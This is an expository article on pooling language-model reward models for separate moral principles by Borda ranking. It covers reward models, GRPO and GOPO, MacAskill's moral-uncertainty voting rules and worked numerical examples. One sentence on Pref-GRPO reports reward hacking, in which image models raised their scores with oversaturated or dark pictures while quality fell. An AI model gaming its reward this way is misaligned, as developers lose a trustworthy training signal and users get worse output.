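# Pooling Reward Models by Rank: Borda Voting Among Moral Principles

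## Reward models for separate principles, and uncertainty among moral theories

Pooling reward models by rank is a method for choosing among a language model's possible responses when moral principles favour different ones. Each principle has its own reward model, a program that scores responses by how well they satisfy that principle. The method ranks the responses under each principle and combines the rankings with the Borda rule, instead of adding up the scores. The Borda rule is an eighteenth-century voting method that the philosopher William MacAskill proposed using when people are unsure which moral theory is correct. Pooling by rank draws on research about training language models and about acting under moral uncertainty.

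### What a reward model measures

After its first round of training, a language model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions well, so developers train it further. Much of this training uses a number for how good a response is, which a reward model supplies. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, define a reward model as a function that assigns a real-valued score to each pair of prompt and response. Developers usually build one from an existing language model by adding a small output layer that turns the model's internal representation of the text into a single score.

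The scores come from comparisons. Judges, either people or other AI models, see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then usually fit the reward model with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score *r*, and that the chance of a judge preferring response *i* to response *j* is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

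Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the judges' recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log *P*(chosen ≻ rejected) over all comparisons.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that only differences between scores matter in this formula. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary. A gap of 1 means the odds are about 2.7 to 1 that a judge picks the higher-scoring response. But this measures how reliably judges agree on which response is better, not how much better it is. If judges notice a small rudeness nearly every time but often miss a serious deception, the fitted gap will be larger for the rudeness. And where the judges always agree, the training loss keeps shrinking as the gap widens,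 so the size of the gap depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large scores. Two reward models with different judges, comparisons and amounts of training therefore have no natural unit in common.

Researchers routinely encounter rewards whose raw values are not directly comparable. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go* (2026) treats the several kinds of reward in its training runs this way, and rescales each kind by its own minimum and maximum before comparing them. The problem can arise even within one system. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a software-writing agent learns partly from its own pairwise judgments of its attempts. The fitted Bradley-Terry scores describe relative preference within one task and do not share a quality scale across tasks, and the method standardizes them within each group of attempts before using them.

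### Candidate sets in selection and in training

A candidate set is the group of responses that a developer samples for one prompt and compares with one another. Its simplest use is best-of-*n* selection, in which the developer samples *n* responses, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score. This leaves the language model unchanged but requires extra computation for each question. Rejection sampling also selects the highest-scoring responses, but then trains the model on them; Lambert gives 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt as typical. Both methods use the scores for a given prompt only to identify the top response.

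Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, uses the whole set. For each prompt the language model produces a group of *G* responses, and a reward model scores each of them. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

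The result is the response's advantage, which sets how far the training step raises the response's probability, or lowers it if the advantage is negative. In the basic version, every token (a word or piece of a word) in the response receives the same advantage. To keep the steps small, the method caps how much any one update can gain from changing a token's probability and penalizes drifting away from a reference copy of the model. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question. The method was attractive mainly because it saves computing resources. The older standard algorithm needed a second model of similar size to estimate the expected score, while this one uses the group's mean.

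Some later variants drop the division by the standard deviation because, as Lambert explains, it inflates the advantages on prompts where nearly all the responses scored alike. With or without the division, a response's advantage depends on the other responses in its group, so a mediocre response gains probability in a weak group and loses it in a strong one. The sizes of the gaps between scores also matter, unlike in best-of-n selection.

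### One score for each principle

An ordinary reward model combines everything its judges cared about into one number. Halpern and colleagues observe that when judges disagree because they hold different values, standard training treats the disagreement as noise around a shared truth. A developer who wants to see the individual considerations, or change the balance between them, needs a separate score for each.

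Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built such a system from Claude's published constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. They turned the document into 329 criteria, covering faults such as overstating certainty, facilitating harmful acts and giving excessively harsh feedback, and used 89 of them in their experiments. An AI judge scores each response on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. For each training prompt, they selected the candidate response with the highest reward, then trained the model on the selected responses. Changing a weight changed the trained model's behaviour in the expected direction, but a higher weight on fulfilling requests made responses both more helpful and more harmful.

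*ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller system with ten safety rules, including one on preventing discrimination. A single reward model gives a separate score between 0 and 1 for each rule, and a weighted sum again combines the scores. Li and colleagues call the choice of how to combine such scores a significant open problem. Their method gives less weight to rules whose ratings spread evenly across the scale, because those rules were worse at picking the response that people preferred. On one dataset, the correlation between this spread and accuracy was −0.96.

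The two systems get their weights in different ways, which affects the problem of units. Gaebler and colleagues fit their starting weights so that the weighted sum predicts an AI model's overall rankings of the responses. This compensates for differences in units: if the scores on one criterion became ten times larger, the fit would make its weight roughly ten times smaller, and the total would barely change. But the fit requires overall rankings, and whoever produces them has already decided how the principles trade off. A developer who starts instead from a view about the principles, such as that honesty deserves 40% of the influence, has no fit to correct for the units. Putting every score between 0 and 1 gives the rules common endpoints, but doesn't establish whether a step from 0.4 to 0.6 on privacy matters as much as the same step on discrimination.

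### Uncertainty among moral theories

Philosophers have also studied this difficulty. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) ask what a person should do when they must act now without knowing which moral theory is right. Their decision-maker has a set of options and a credence in each theory, which is a degree of belief, expressible as a number between 0 and 1, that the theory is correct. Under each theory, an option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it.

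Where the numbers allow it, they recommend maximizing expected choiceworthiness. For each option, multiply its choiceworthiness under each theory by the credence in that theory, add up the products, and choose the option with the largest total:

$$EC(a) = \sum_i c_i \, CW_i(a)$$

Here *c* is the credence in theory *i* and *CW* is the choiceworthiness of option *a* under that theory. One argument for the rule is that stakes seem to matter as well as probabilities. Suppose someone has 51% credence in a theory on which option A is fine and option B is slightly wrong, and 49% credence in a theory on which A is gravely wrong and B is fine. Following the more likely theory means choosing A, but MacAskill and colleagues think B is the sensible hedge.

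They also argue that, for consistency, people should treat moral uncertainty as they treat ordinary uncertainty about facts. Someone might refuse to eat any animal that counts as a person, be unsure whether chickens do, and not know whether the doubt is about what chickens can experience, which is a question of fact, or about which capacities make something a person, which is a moral question. It would be odd if the right decision depended on which kind of doubt it was. The thousandth digit of π could not have been different, yet it is reasonable to pay up to ten cents for a bet that returns a dollar if that digit is a 7, so it doesn't seem to help to object that moral truths, unlike the weather, could not have been different.

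There are two obstacles to computing the sum. The first is that some theories may only rank options. MacAskill and colleagues suggest Kant's ethics as a plausible example. On this view, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask whether the first gap is larger than the second. Choiceworthiness on such a theory has an ordinal scale, so any transformation that keeps the order is allowed. The numbers 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 represent it equally well, and an average of such numbers is therefore meaningless.

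Other theories give meaning to the size of differences in choiceworthiness. A utilitarian who maximizes expected wellbeing might be indifferent between saving one person for certain and a coin flip between saving two people and saving nobody. That indifference means the step from saving nobody to saving one is as large as the step from saving one to saving two. Choiceworthiness then has an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Multiplying all the numbers by a positive constant *k* and adding a constant *b* leaves the ratios between differences unchanged.

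Even so, an interval scale only lets us compare how much is at stake within a single theory. On a rights-based theory it is wrong to kill one person to save fifty, and on utilitarianism it is wrong not to. MacAskill and colleagues see no intuitive answer to whether more is at stake according to the first theory or the second, and without one it is hard to see what could settle the question. They think such comparisons between theories are often, but not always, possible.

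If each theory's choiceworthiness is multiplied by *k* and then shifted by *b*, with a different *k* and *b* for each theory, the added constants change every option's total by the same amount, so they cannot change the order. The multipliers can change the order, because the sum now weights theory *i* by its credence *c* times *k*. Choosing a theory's unit therefore means choosing its weight, and where nothing fixes the unit, the stated credence does not determine the theory's influence.

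Derek Parfit called the problem of comparing theories fatal, and other philosophers concluded from these obstacles that one can only follow the theory one finds most likely. *Moral Uncertainty* argues instead that the decision rule should depend on how much information the theories provide. When theories have interval scales and comparable units, it recommends maximizing expected choiceworthiness. For theories that only rank options, it defends the Borda rule. For theories with interval scales but no common unit, it defends variance voting, which first rescales each theory's values to equal variance.

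### How far the two problems match

For language models, a principle reward model, which scores responses under a single stated moral principle, replaces a moral theory. The weight on its scores replaces the credence, and the sampled responses replace the options. A weighted sum of raw scores is then expected choiceworthiness, computed as if all the reward models used the same unit.

The match between reward models and moral theories is loose in several ways. A theory's verdict on an option is, by definition, what the theory implies, but a reward model's score only estimates what the principle implies and can be wrong. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on 50 principles stated in words, using reference rankings that four language models produced and human annotators checked. Existing reward models generalized poorly to new principles, although the paper's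 own model, trained for this purpose, did better. The principles concerned the quality of the writing, such as its structure and tone, and there is little reason to expect moral principles to be easier. So a developer may have high credence in honesty and still distrust the honesty model. The weights in *ENCORE* are closer to a measure of trust in the model. A single number per principle has to represent both that trust and the developer's credence in the principle.

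A principle is also not a complete theory, but MacAskill and colleagues allow their "theories" to include partial theories and even single moral considerations, so their framework can accommodate principles. The meaning of the weights changes, though. Read strictly, a credence of 0.4 in honesty is a 40% belief that honesty alone determines what to say. Most people who care about both honesty and avoiding harm believe that both matter at once, so their weights express relative importance. The arithmetic is the same either way, but an argument based on how to treat probabilities supports it only when the weights are credences.

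Bradley-Terry scores are on an interval scale as predictions about judges, but a gap twice as large may not reflect a moral difference twice as large because, as noted earlier, judges can agree strongly about something unimportant. Whether to keep only the order of the scores or also their spacing depends largely on whether the gaps track the size of moral differences. Finally, the philosophers' options cover everything the decision-maker could do, while a candidate set contains only a handful of the enormous number of responses the model could have written.

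### A worked example: four responses to one prompt

Suppose a user asks whether a novel that took ten years to write is ready for publishers, and it is not. The language model produces four candidate responses. A gently says that the book has problems but not how serious they are. B says plainly that no publisher is likely to take it, and explains why. C avoids the question and steers the user toward a different project. D says that the book is ready and leaves the next step to the user. Three reward models, one for each principle, score the responses. The principles have credences of 0.3 for avoiding harm, 0.4 for honesty and 0.3 for respect for autonomy.

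| Response | Avoiding harm (0.3) | Honesty (0.4) | Respect for autonomy (0.3) | Weighted raw sum | Sum with honesty × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.2 | 3 | 3.38 | 4.10 |
| B | 2 | 0.9 | 4 | 2.16 | 5.40 |
| C | 4 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.54 | 1.90 |
| D | 6 | 0 | 2 | 2.40 | 2.40 |

For A the raw sum is 0.3 × 8 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 3 = 3.38, and for B it is 0.3 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.16. A wins comfortably. Although two of the three principles rank B first, B comes third, behind the response that tells the user something false.

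The honesty scores happen to lie between 0 and 1. If the designer of the honesty model had asked for ratings from 0 to 10, the same judgments would have produced scores of 9, 2, 1 and 0. B would then win with a total of 5.40 to A's 4.10, even though the credences and the judgments of the four responses are unchanged. B overtakes A once the honesty scores are multiplied by about 5.4.

The amount by which each principle can change the total helps explain the original result. The harm scores run from 2 to 8, so at a credence of 0.3 they can separate two responses by up to 1.8 points. Honesty has the highest credence of the three, but its scores can separate two responses by at most 0.36 points. Multiplying the honesty scores by ten has the same effect on the order as keeping the old scale and raising honesty's share of the weight from 40% to about 87%.

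The change of scale changes which response the user sees in best-of-n selection, and it also changes what the model learns in GRPO. With the original sums, the advantage of B, the plain answer, is about −0.32, so training makes B less likely. With the larger honesty scale, its advantage is about +1.40, so training makes it more likely. Dividing by the standard deviation does not prevent this, because the totals already include the honesty scores when GRPO normalizes them. The honesty model ranks the responses B, A, C, D at either scale, and the Borda rule uses only that ranking from it.

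## Turning scores into ranks and pooling them

Because the Borda rule uses only rankings, a developer can apply it without first finding a common unit for the scores.

### The procedure

For each prompt, the developer takes four steps:

1. Sample a candidate set of *G* responses, and score every response with every principle reward model.
2. Under each principle separately, give a response one point for every candidate that scored lower and half a point for every other candidate that scored the same.
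3. Multiply each principle's points by its credence, and add up the results for each response.
4. Return the response with the highest total, or convert the totals into advantages and take a training step.

If *r* is the score of response *y* under principle *i*, and *c* is the credence in that principle, the points *b* and the total *B* are

$$b_i(y) = \#\{y' : r_i(y') < r_i(y)\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\#\{y' \neq y : r_i(y') = r_i(y)\}, \qquad B(y) = \sum_i c_i\, b_i(y)$$

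where # means "the number of". These points are the version of the Borda score that counts only the candidates ranked below. The version that subtracts the number above from the number below equals 2*b* − (*G* − 1), so it gives the same order.

For the four responses to the novelist, the points are:

| Response | Avoiding harm (0.3) | Honesty (0.4) | Respect for autonomy (0.3) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
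| A | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.3 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2.1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

A's total is 0.3 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.3, which is 0.2 more than B's. B is one place above A on honesty and autonomy, which together have 70% of the credence, so those principles put B ahead by 0.7. But A is three places above B on avoiding harm, which has the other 30%, and that is worth 0.9. The gentle answer therefore wins even though principles with most of the credence prefer the plain one. Voting theorists have long disagreed about whether such a result is a reasonable compromise or a defect of the rule.

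Borda voting needs a rule for ties because they can decide the result. Suppose the honesty model gave A and C the same score. Each would earn 1.5 points, one for beating D and half for tying with the other, and A's total would fall to 2.1, the same as B's. If the software broke the tie by the order in which the responses arrived, A's total would be either 2.3 or 1.9, so arrival order would decide the winner. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026), which ranks language models by treating test questions as voters, gives tied models the average of their ranks. This has the same effect as awarding half-points.

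If a principle is irrelevant to a prompt, all the candidates should tie under it, and it adds the same amount to every total. But reward models usually produce decimals, which rarely tie. A model that scores four equally honest responses at 0.501, 0.500, 0.499 and 0.498 still ranks them, and that ranking gets the full 40% of the weight. The developer could treat small gaps as ties, but would have to decide what counts as small on each model's scale, which brings back part of the problem of units.

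### Invariance to rescaling, and its cost

Multiplying the honesty scores by ten made B overtake A in the raw sum, but it doesn't change the Borda totals. The points depend only on which of two scores is larger, and a strictly increasing function never changes that. The developer could cube the honesty scores, or apply a different strictly increasing function to each reward model's scores on each prompt, and every Borda total would stay the same.

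Each principle also assigns the same set of points, from 0 to 3 in this example, so its credence determines how far it can separate two responses. Honesty, which had the least influence on the raw sum, can now separate them by up to 1.2 points, and each of the other principles by up to 0.9.

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, give a more general version of this argument for agents trained by reinforcement learning. They ask which policy, or way of acting, would suit a group of people with different reward functions. Doubling one person's rewards doesn't change which policy is best for that person, so nobody could infer the correct scale from that person's behaviour. Alamdari and colleagues conclude that methods unaffected by such rescaling are strongly preferable, and the Borda rule is one of those they adapt.

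The drawback is that the rule ignores the size of every gap. The honesty model scored B 0.7 above A and A only 0.1 above C, yet each gap counts as one place. More seriously, B is already last on avoiding harm with a score of 2, so its total would still be 2.1 if it had contained something dangerous and scored −100. Yu and colleagues trained their reward model with a larger penalty for swapping responses with true scores of 5 and 2 than for swapping responses with scores of 2 and 1, a distinction the Borda rule cannot make.

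Ranking also corrects only some of a reward model's faults. It removes exaggerated differences between scores but keeps any mistakes in the order of the responses. In *ODRPO*, Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026) had one AI judge score the same eight responses 16 times on a scale from 1 to 10, for each of 1,000 prompts. They measured agreement between the repeated rankings with Kendall's *W*, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. The median was 0.614, well below the 0.9 they suggest for stable training. The same judge can therefore rank a response differently from one scoring run to the next.

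### Existing uses of rank pooling

Even an ordinary reward model pools its judges by something like the Borda rule. Halpern and colleagues define a response's Borda score as the probability that a randomly chosen judge prefers it to a response drawn from the comparison distribution. In the idealized case they consider, with unlimited comparisons and no restriction on the reward function, fitting the Bradley-Terry model orders the responses exactly by this score. But the reward model still gives each response a single score, with no separate weight for each principle.

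Other researchers apply the rule openly, mostly to evaluate models or select answers. *Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains* (2025), on language models for personal finance, has AI judges rank competing systems' answers and averages the Borda points across questions and judges. The paper notes that equal spacing between ranks can hide a large jump in quality near the top. *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models* (2025) has one model attempt a question several times, ranking the possible answers each time, and counts each ranking as a vote. If last place earns one point, second place two and first place three, then the rankings *a*, *b*, *c* and *b*, *c*, *a* give *b* the win with 5 points, against 4 for *a* and 3 for *c*.

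There is also some evidence that averaging raw scores works badly when judges use their scales differently. *EvoLM* (2026) compares five ways of combining rewards from five small AI judges. On one benchmark, averaging gave 37.9%, while the best other method gave 46.2%. The paper's explanation is that averaging across judges with different calibration destroys the order of the responses. However, none of the five methods was the Borda rule, and adding judges did not improve the training signal at all. The results therefore support the claim that averaging raw scores is a problem more than they support any particular alternative.

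Rankings can also be pooled without the Borda rule. To build the reference rankings for their benchmark, Yu and colleagues looked for the longest sequence of responses in which enough of the four judges, for example three, agreed on the order of every pair. Leaving out disputed responses is reasonable for a benchmark but awkward for a training step that needs an advantage for each response. The name "Borda" can also mislead. The "Borda reward" in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) measures how many positions in a model's ranking match the ranking of one group of people. The groups' rewards are then combined by taking the mean, minimum or maximum, or with adaptive weights.

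None of this work treats the voters as moral theories. In machine learning, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) probably came closest in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*. They gave each moral theory a reward function and a credence, and trained agents on versions of the trolley problem in small grid worlds. But they assumed that the size of the difference between two options is meaningful within each theory, and they used variance voting and a system that gives each theory a voting budget, rather than ranks. More recently, Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, let the credence in a theory vary from action to action. For example, a firefighting robot might give utilitarianism less weight when judging an action whose consequences it has no time to work out. They also combine choiceworthiness values rather than ranks. Pooling principle reward models by rank, with credences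 as the weights, appears to be an untested combination of existing methods.

### Training on the ranks from one reward model

One of those parts is training on ranks, which researchers have tried with a single reward model. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, replaced GRPO's standardized scores with evenly spaced ranks. They argue that a reward model learns from comparisons, so its judgment of which response is better should be more reliable than its judgment of how much better. Their method, Group Ordinal Policy Optimization (GOPO), gives the top response an advantage of 2, the bottom one −2, and spaces the others evenly between them:

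$$\text{advantage}_i = 2 - (\rho_i - 1)\,\frac{4}{G-1}$$

Here ρ is the response's rank, with 1 for the best. In a group of eight, the advantages fall from 2 in steps of about 0.57. The rest of GRPO stays the same.

Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on summarization, chat and instruction-following, using 128 prompts per training step and eight responses per prompt. GPT-5 then compared responses from GOPO and GRPO models after equal numbers of steps. It judged helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the response that won on most of the five criteria won the comparison. For the largest model, GPT-5 preferred GOPO's summaries in 52% to 61% of cases, depending on the training step and the randomness of sampling. In chat the benefit was smaller and less consistent, with a range of 46% to 59%. GOPO also reached GRPO's best reward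 on held-out prompts in about half as many steps. At that point, GPT-5 rated its responses about level with those of the fully trained GRPO model.

It may seem odd that ignoring the sizes of rewards led to higher average rewards. One possible reason is that GOPO takes larger steps. The gradient, which determines how the model's parameters change, averages a contribution from each response, multiplied by that response's advantage. If the random variation in these contributions is uncorrelated and equally large, the expected squared size of the random part of the gradient is proportional to the average squared advantage. GRPO's standardization makes that average exactly 1. For GOPO, Choi and colleagues derive

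$$\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)}$$

which is about 1.71 for eight responses and approaches 1.33 for very large groups.

This larger gradient comes from using 2 and −2 as the endpoints, not from using ranks. With eight responses, evenly spaced ranks from about 1.53 to −1.53 would have an average square of 1, like GRPO's advantages. GOPO also moved the models away from their starting point faster, as the derivation predicts. The main comparisons used equal numbers of steps, so they do not show how much of the gain came from discarding reward sizes and how much from larger updates. Running GOPO with the smaller endpoints would help separate the two.

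Ranks limit the effect of outliers. One extreme score in a group of eight can get a standardized advantage as high as about 2.65, while GOPO's advantages never exceed 2. But GOPO always spreads the advantages over the whole range, even when the responses are almost equally good. Choi and colleagues regard this as a way to learn from small but reliable differences. If the judge is as inconsistent as the one Patel and colleagues tested, the model could also learn from noise. The formula assumes that every response has its own rank, and Choi and colleagues give no rule for ties.

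*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) computes almost the same advantages in a different way, for models that generate images. A preference model compares every pair of images in a group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. This win rate equals the image's Borda points divided by *G* − 1. GRPO then standardizes the win rates as usual. If the comparisons produce a consistent order without ties, the resulting advantages differ from GOPO's only by a constant factor. Wang and colleagues wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which a model's score keeps rising while the quality of its output falls. Their image models had learned to produce oversaturated or unnaturally dark pictures, and they attributed this to GRPO magnifying tiny gaps between scores. Their method substantially reduced the problem and raised the overall score on their own benchmark by 5.84%,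 although it used a pairwise preference model as well as ranks.

Patel and colleagues propose a third method, which preserves some of the spacing between scores. It turns a score from 1 to 10 into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the response scored at least 7. It computes an advantage at each of these thresholds and adds them up. A response that leads its rival by three points passes three more thresholds, so the result, unlike a rank, can change when the judge spreads its scores further apart. In tests on a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, two versions of the method improved the average over three benchmarks by 1.2% and 2.5% relative to GRPO.

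### Adding the ranks across principles

Extending GOPO to several principles is straightforward on paper. The developer computes a GOPO advantage for each response under each principle, multiplies it by the credence and adds up the results. If the credences sum to one and there are no ties, the sum is

$$\sum_i c_i\,\text{advantage}_i(y) = \frac{4}{G-1}\,B(y) - 2$$

so it is the Borda total on a different scale. In the example, A gets 4/3 × 2.3 − 2 = 1.07 and B gets 0.80, while D gets −0.80 and C gets −1.07. This follows from the formulas, but Choi and colleagues did not test it, and their results with one reward model do not establish that it would train a good model on several principles.

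The developer has to rank each reward model's scores before combining them. If the developer applied GOPO to the weighted sum of raw scores, the result would still depend on the units. B's advantage would be −0.67 with the original honesty scores and 2 with those scores multiplied by ten. *GDPO* (2026) also processes each reward separately before adding, but it standardizes the scores instead of ranking them, so the relative sizes of the gaps between scores still matter.

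The developer could use the sum directly, or follow GRPO and standardize the Borda totals, which would give A 1.13 and B 0.85. The two methods give similar results here, but they can differ greatly when principles conflict. Suppose there are only two principles, with credences of 0.51 and 0.49, and they rank the responses in opposite orders. The summed advantages run from 0.04 to −0.04, so the training step has almost no effect. Standardizing would scale them up to the usual size, and the model would learn the first principle's order almost as if the second did not exist. Using the sum directly therefore seems better if training should be cautious where the principles disagree.

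### Selecting a response and training on the totals

Best-of-*n* selection, like an election, uses the totals only to pick a winner. The developer returns A, and B's total of 2.1 has no further effect. GRPO uses all the totals. A and B are both above the group's average of 1.5, so training makes both more likely, with B getting three-quarters as strong a push as A. A user who asks the trained model about an unready novel may then get either the gentle answer or the plain one by chance.

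A ranking mistake can also affect training without affecting best-of-*n*. If the honesty model had swapped C and D, A would still have won with the same total, so best-of-*n* would have returned the same response. But the swap would change how strongly the model being trained learns to avoid C and D. *GRRM* (2026) points out, in work on machine translation, that a wrong order within the group pushes the model in the wrong direction.

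Training therefore depends on the sizes of the Borda totals, while an election depends only on their order. Any increasing function of the totals would elect the same response, but different functions would give different advantages. One developer might give A nearly all the reinforcement and another might divide it almost equally between A and B, and both would respect the Borda order. Even if A is the right choice, it doesn't follow that B should get 75% as much reinforcement. A developer who wants training to follow the election more closely could use rejection sampling and train only on A.

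Repeated training creates another difference. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) analysed rewards that depend on the other responses in the group. Training on win rates cannot raise their average within a group, because each win for one response is a loss for another. Gao and colleagues describe GRPO in this setting as a zero-sum tournament, in which each response gains by beating the others. They show that, for groups of more than two, the expected update is not the gradient of any fixed objective. The same applies to Borda totals, which are weighted sums of win rates multiplied by a constant.

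In the novel example, this can reverse the result. Selecting from the original four responses returns A, but continued training on the same principles and credences can produce a model that answers with B. This happens if A, B, C and D are the only possible responses, they start out equally likely, and training uses the summed ranks directly, without a penalty for moving away from the original model. At first A gains probability faster than B, because it beats both C and D under every principle. As training makes C and D rarer, A is compared with B more often, and B ranks above A under principles with 70% of the credence. Once C and D together make up less than 40% of the model's responses, B starts to gain on A, and in this simplified case B eventually becomes the model's only response.

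## The case for Borda voting among moral theories, and its rivals

B would beat A in a direct vote with 70% of the credence, yet the Borda rule elects A from the original four responses. The Borda rule's defenders and critics disagree about whether a good rule would do that. MacAskill defended the Borda rule in a 2016 article and then, with Bykvist and Ord, in *Moral Uncertainty*. The argument concerns people whose moral theories only rank the options, and it relies mostly on eliminating other rules.

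### Rules that count only first places

Someone who cannot compare units across theories could follow the theory with the highest credence, a rule philosophers call My Favourite Theory. Or they could add up the credence of the theories that rank each option first and choose the option most likely to be best, a rule called My Favourite Option.

MacAskill and colleagues test both rules on a case they call Judge. A judge is very confident that a man accused of murder is innocent, but an acquittal would set off a riot and cause several deaths. A conviction would send the crowd home. A retrial would lead to an acquittal later, when a riot is much less likely. The judge has credence in three theories:

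| Theory | Credence | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A form of utilitarianism | 0.35 | Convict | Retrial | Acquit |
| A form of common-sense morality | 0.34 | Retrial | Acquit | Convict |
| A deontological theory | 0.31 | Acquit | Retrial | Convict |

Both rules select convicting an innocent man, because that option is first under the theory with 35% of the credence, even though it is last under the other two theories, which have 65% between them. A retrial is almost as likely to be best, and the judge can be certain that it is at least second best. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that a rule which ignores everything below first place discards relevant information. Under the Borda rule, which uses that information, and with credences as percentages, conviction gets 35 × 2 = 70 points, a retrial gets 35 + 34 × 2 + 31 = 134, and acquittal gets 34 + 31 × 2 = 96.

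My Favourite Theory has other problems. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *Vive la Différence?*, notes that people may spread their credence over hundreds or thousands of theories, so that the favourite has only a tiny share. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, objects to what the rule recommends over a sequence of choices, but the objection also applies to the Borda rule.

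In the novel example, both of these rules return B. Honesty has the highest credence and ranks B first. Autonomy also ranks B first, so B has a 70% chance of being best. Rejecting the rules because of Judge therefore doesn't show that B is the wrong response to the novelist.

### Head-to-head majorities and changes in credence

Judge also fails to distinguish the Borda rule from its most serious competitors, Condorcet methods. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in head-to-head comparisons weighted by credence, and a Condorcet method is any rule that elects such an option whenever there is one. In Judge, the retrial is the Condorcet winner because it beats conviction by 65 to 35 and acquittal by 69 to 31. Condorcet methods take lower rankings into account, and MacAskill and colleagues call them the gold standard of voting theory.

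Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose three theories, with credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, rank three options X > Y > Z, Y > Z > X and Z > X > Y respectively. Then X beats Y by 0.7 to 0.3, Y beats Z by 0.6 to 0.4, and Z beats X by 0.7 to 0.3. Condorcet methods differ in how they break such a cycle. The Simpson-Kramer method chooses the option whose worst defeat is smallest, which is Z, because it loses to Y by only 0.2, while X and Y each have a defeat of 0.4. The Borda rule also chooses Z.

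MacAskill and colleagues reject Condorcet methods because they can violate a condition the paper proposes, called Updating Consistency. Suppose a theory and the voting rule both rank one option above another. If the decision-maker becomes more confident in that theory and reduces all other credences in proportion, the rule should still rank the first option higher. In *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, MacAskill calls this condition the key reason for preferring the Borda rule to other voting systems.

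The book shows a failure of the condition with a case called Tactical Decisions. A military commander must take aid through enemy territory and has four options:

- **Hospital:** bomb an enemy hospital as a distraction, killing 10 civilians. All 100 soldiers on each side survive.
- **Factory:** bomb an ammunition factory, killing 10 engineers. On each side, 90 soldiers survive.
- **Status quo:** make no attack in advance. On each side, 75 soldiers survive.
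- **Weapons:** arm the convoy heavily. Of the commander's soldiers, 95 survive, and no enemy soldiers do.

The commander gives some credence to five moral theories. After hearing new arguments, the commander becomes much more confident in the last one, which prohibits killing civilians or engineers as a means to an end.

| Theory | Ranking, best first | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
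| Utilitarianism | Hospital, factory, status quo, weapons | 5/16 | 5/20 |
| Partialist consequentialism | Weapons, hospital, factory, status quo | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| Mild non-consequentialism | Weapons, hospital, status quo, factory | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| Moderate non-consequentialism | Factory, status quo, weapons, hospital | 4/16 | 4/20 |
| Thoroughgoing non-consequentialism | Status quo, weapons, factory, hospital | 1/16 | 5/20 |

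The Simpson-Kramer method looks at each option's worst defeat, and the Borda rule looks at its total:

| Option | Worst defeat before | Worst defeat after | Borda total before | Borda total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 37.5 points | 50 points | 1.69 | 1.35 |
| Factory | 37.5 points | 10 points | 1.63 | 1.50 |
| Status quo | 50 points | 20 points | 1.19 | 1.55 |
| Weapons | 25 points | 40 points | 1.50 | 1.60 |

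At first, the Simpson-Kramer method chooses heavy weapons. When the commander becomes more confident in the thoroughgoing theory, the method instead chooses to bomb the factory, which that theory ranks below heavy weapons. This happens because the theory's first choice is the status quo, so the extra credence increases the margin by which the status quo defeats heavy weapons. It also reduces the margin by which the hospital defeats the factory. Two more sophisticated Condorcet methods, the Schulze method and Ranked Pairs, give the same two answers.

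The Borda rule moves the other way. It switches from the hospital, which the thoroughgoing theory ranks last, to heavy weapons, which that theory ranks second. (A footnote in the book gives the thoroughgoing theory a weight of 4 instead of 5 after the change. Correcting this swaps the middle two options but leaves heavy weapons first.)

Every Condorcet method has this problem in some cases. The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with four or more options, every such method sometimes gives voters a worse result because they took part. Adding voters who share a ranking corresponds to raising the credence of a theory. Most candidate sets are large enough for the theorem to apply, but it doesn't show that bad cases are common. MacAskill and colleagues consider even one such case disqualifying, which seems more reasonable for a general theory of rational choice than for a developer who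 sets the weights once and leaves them alone.

### From scoring rules to the Borda rule

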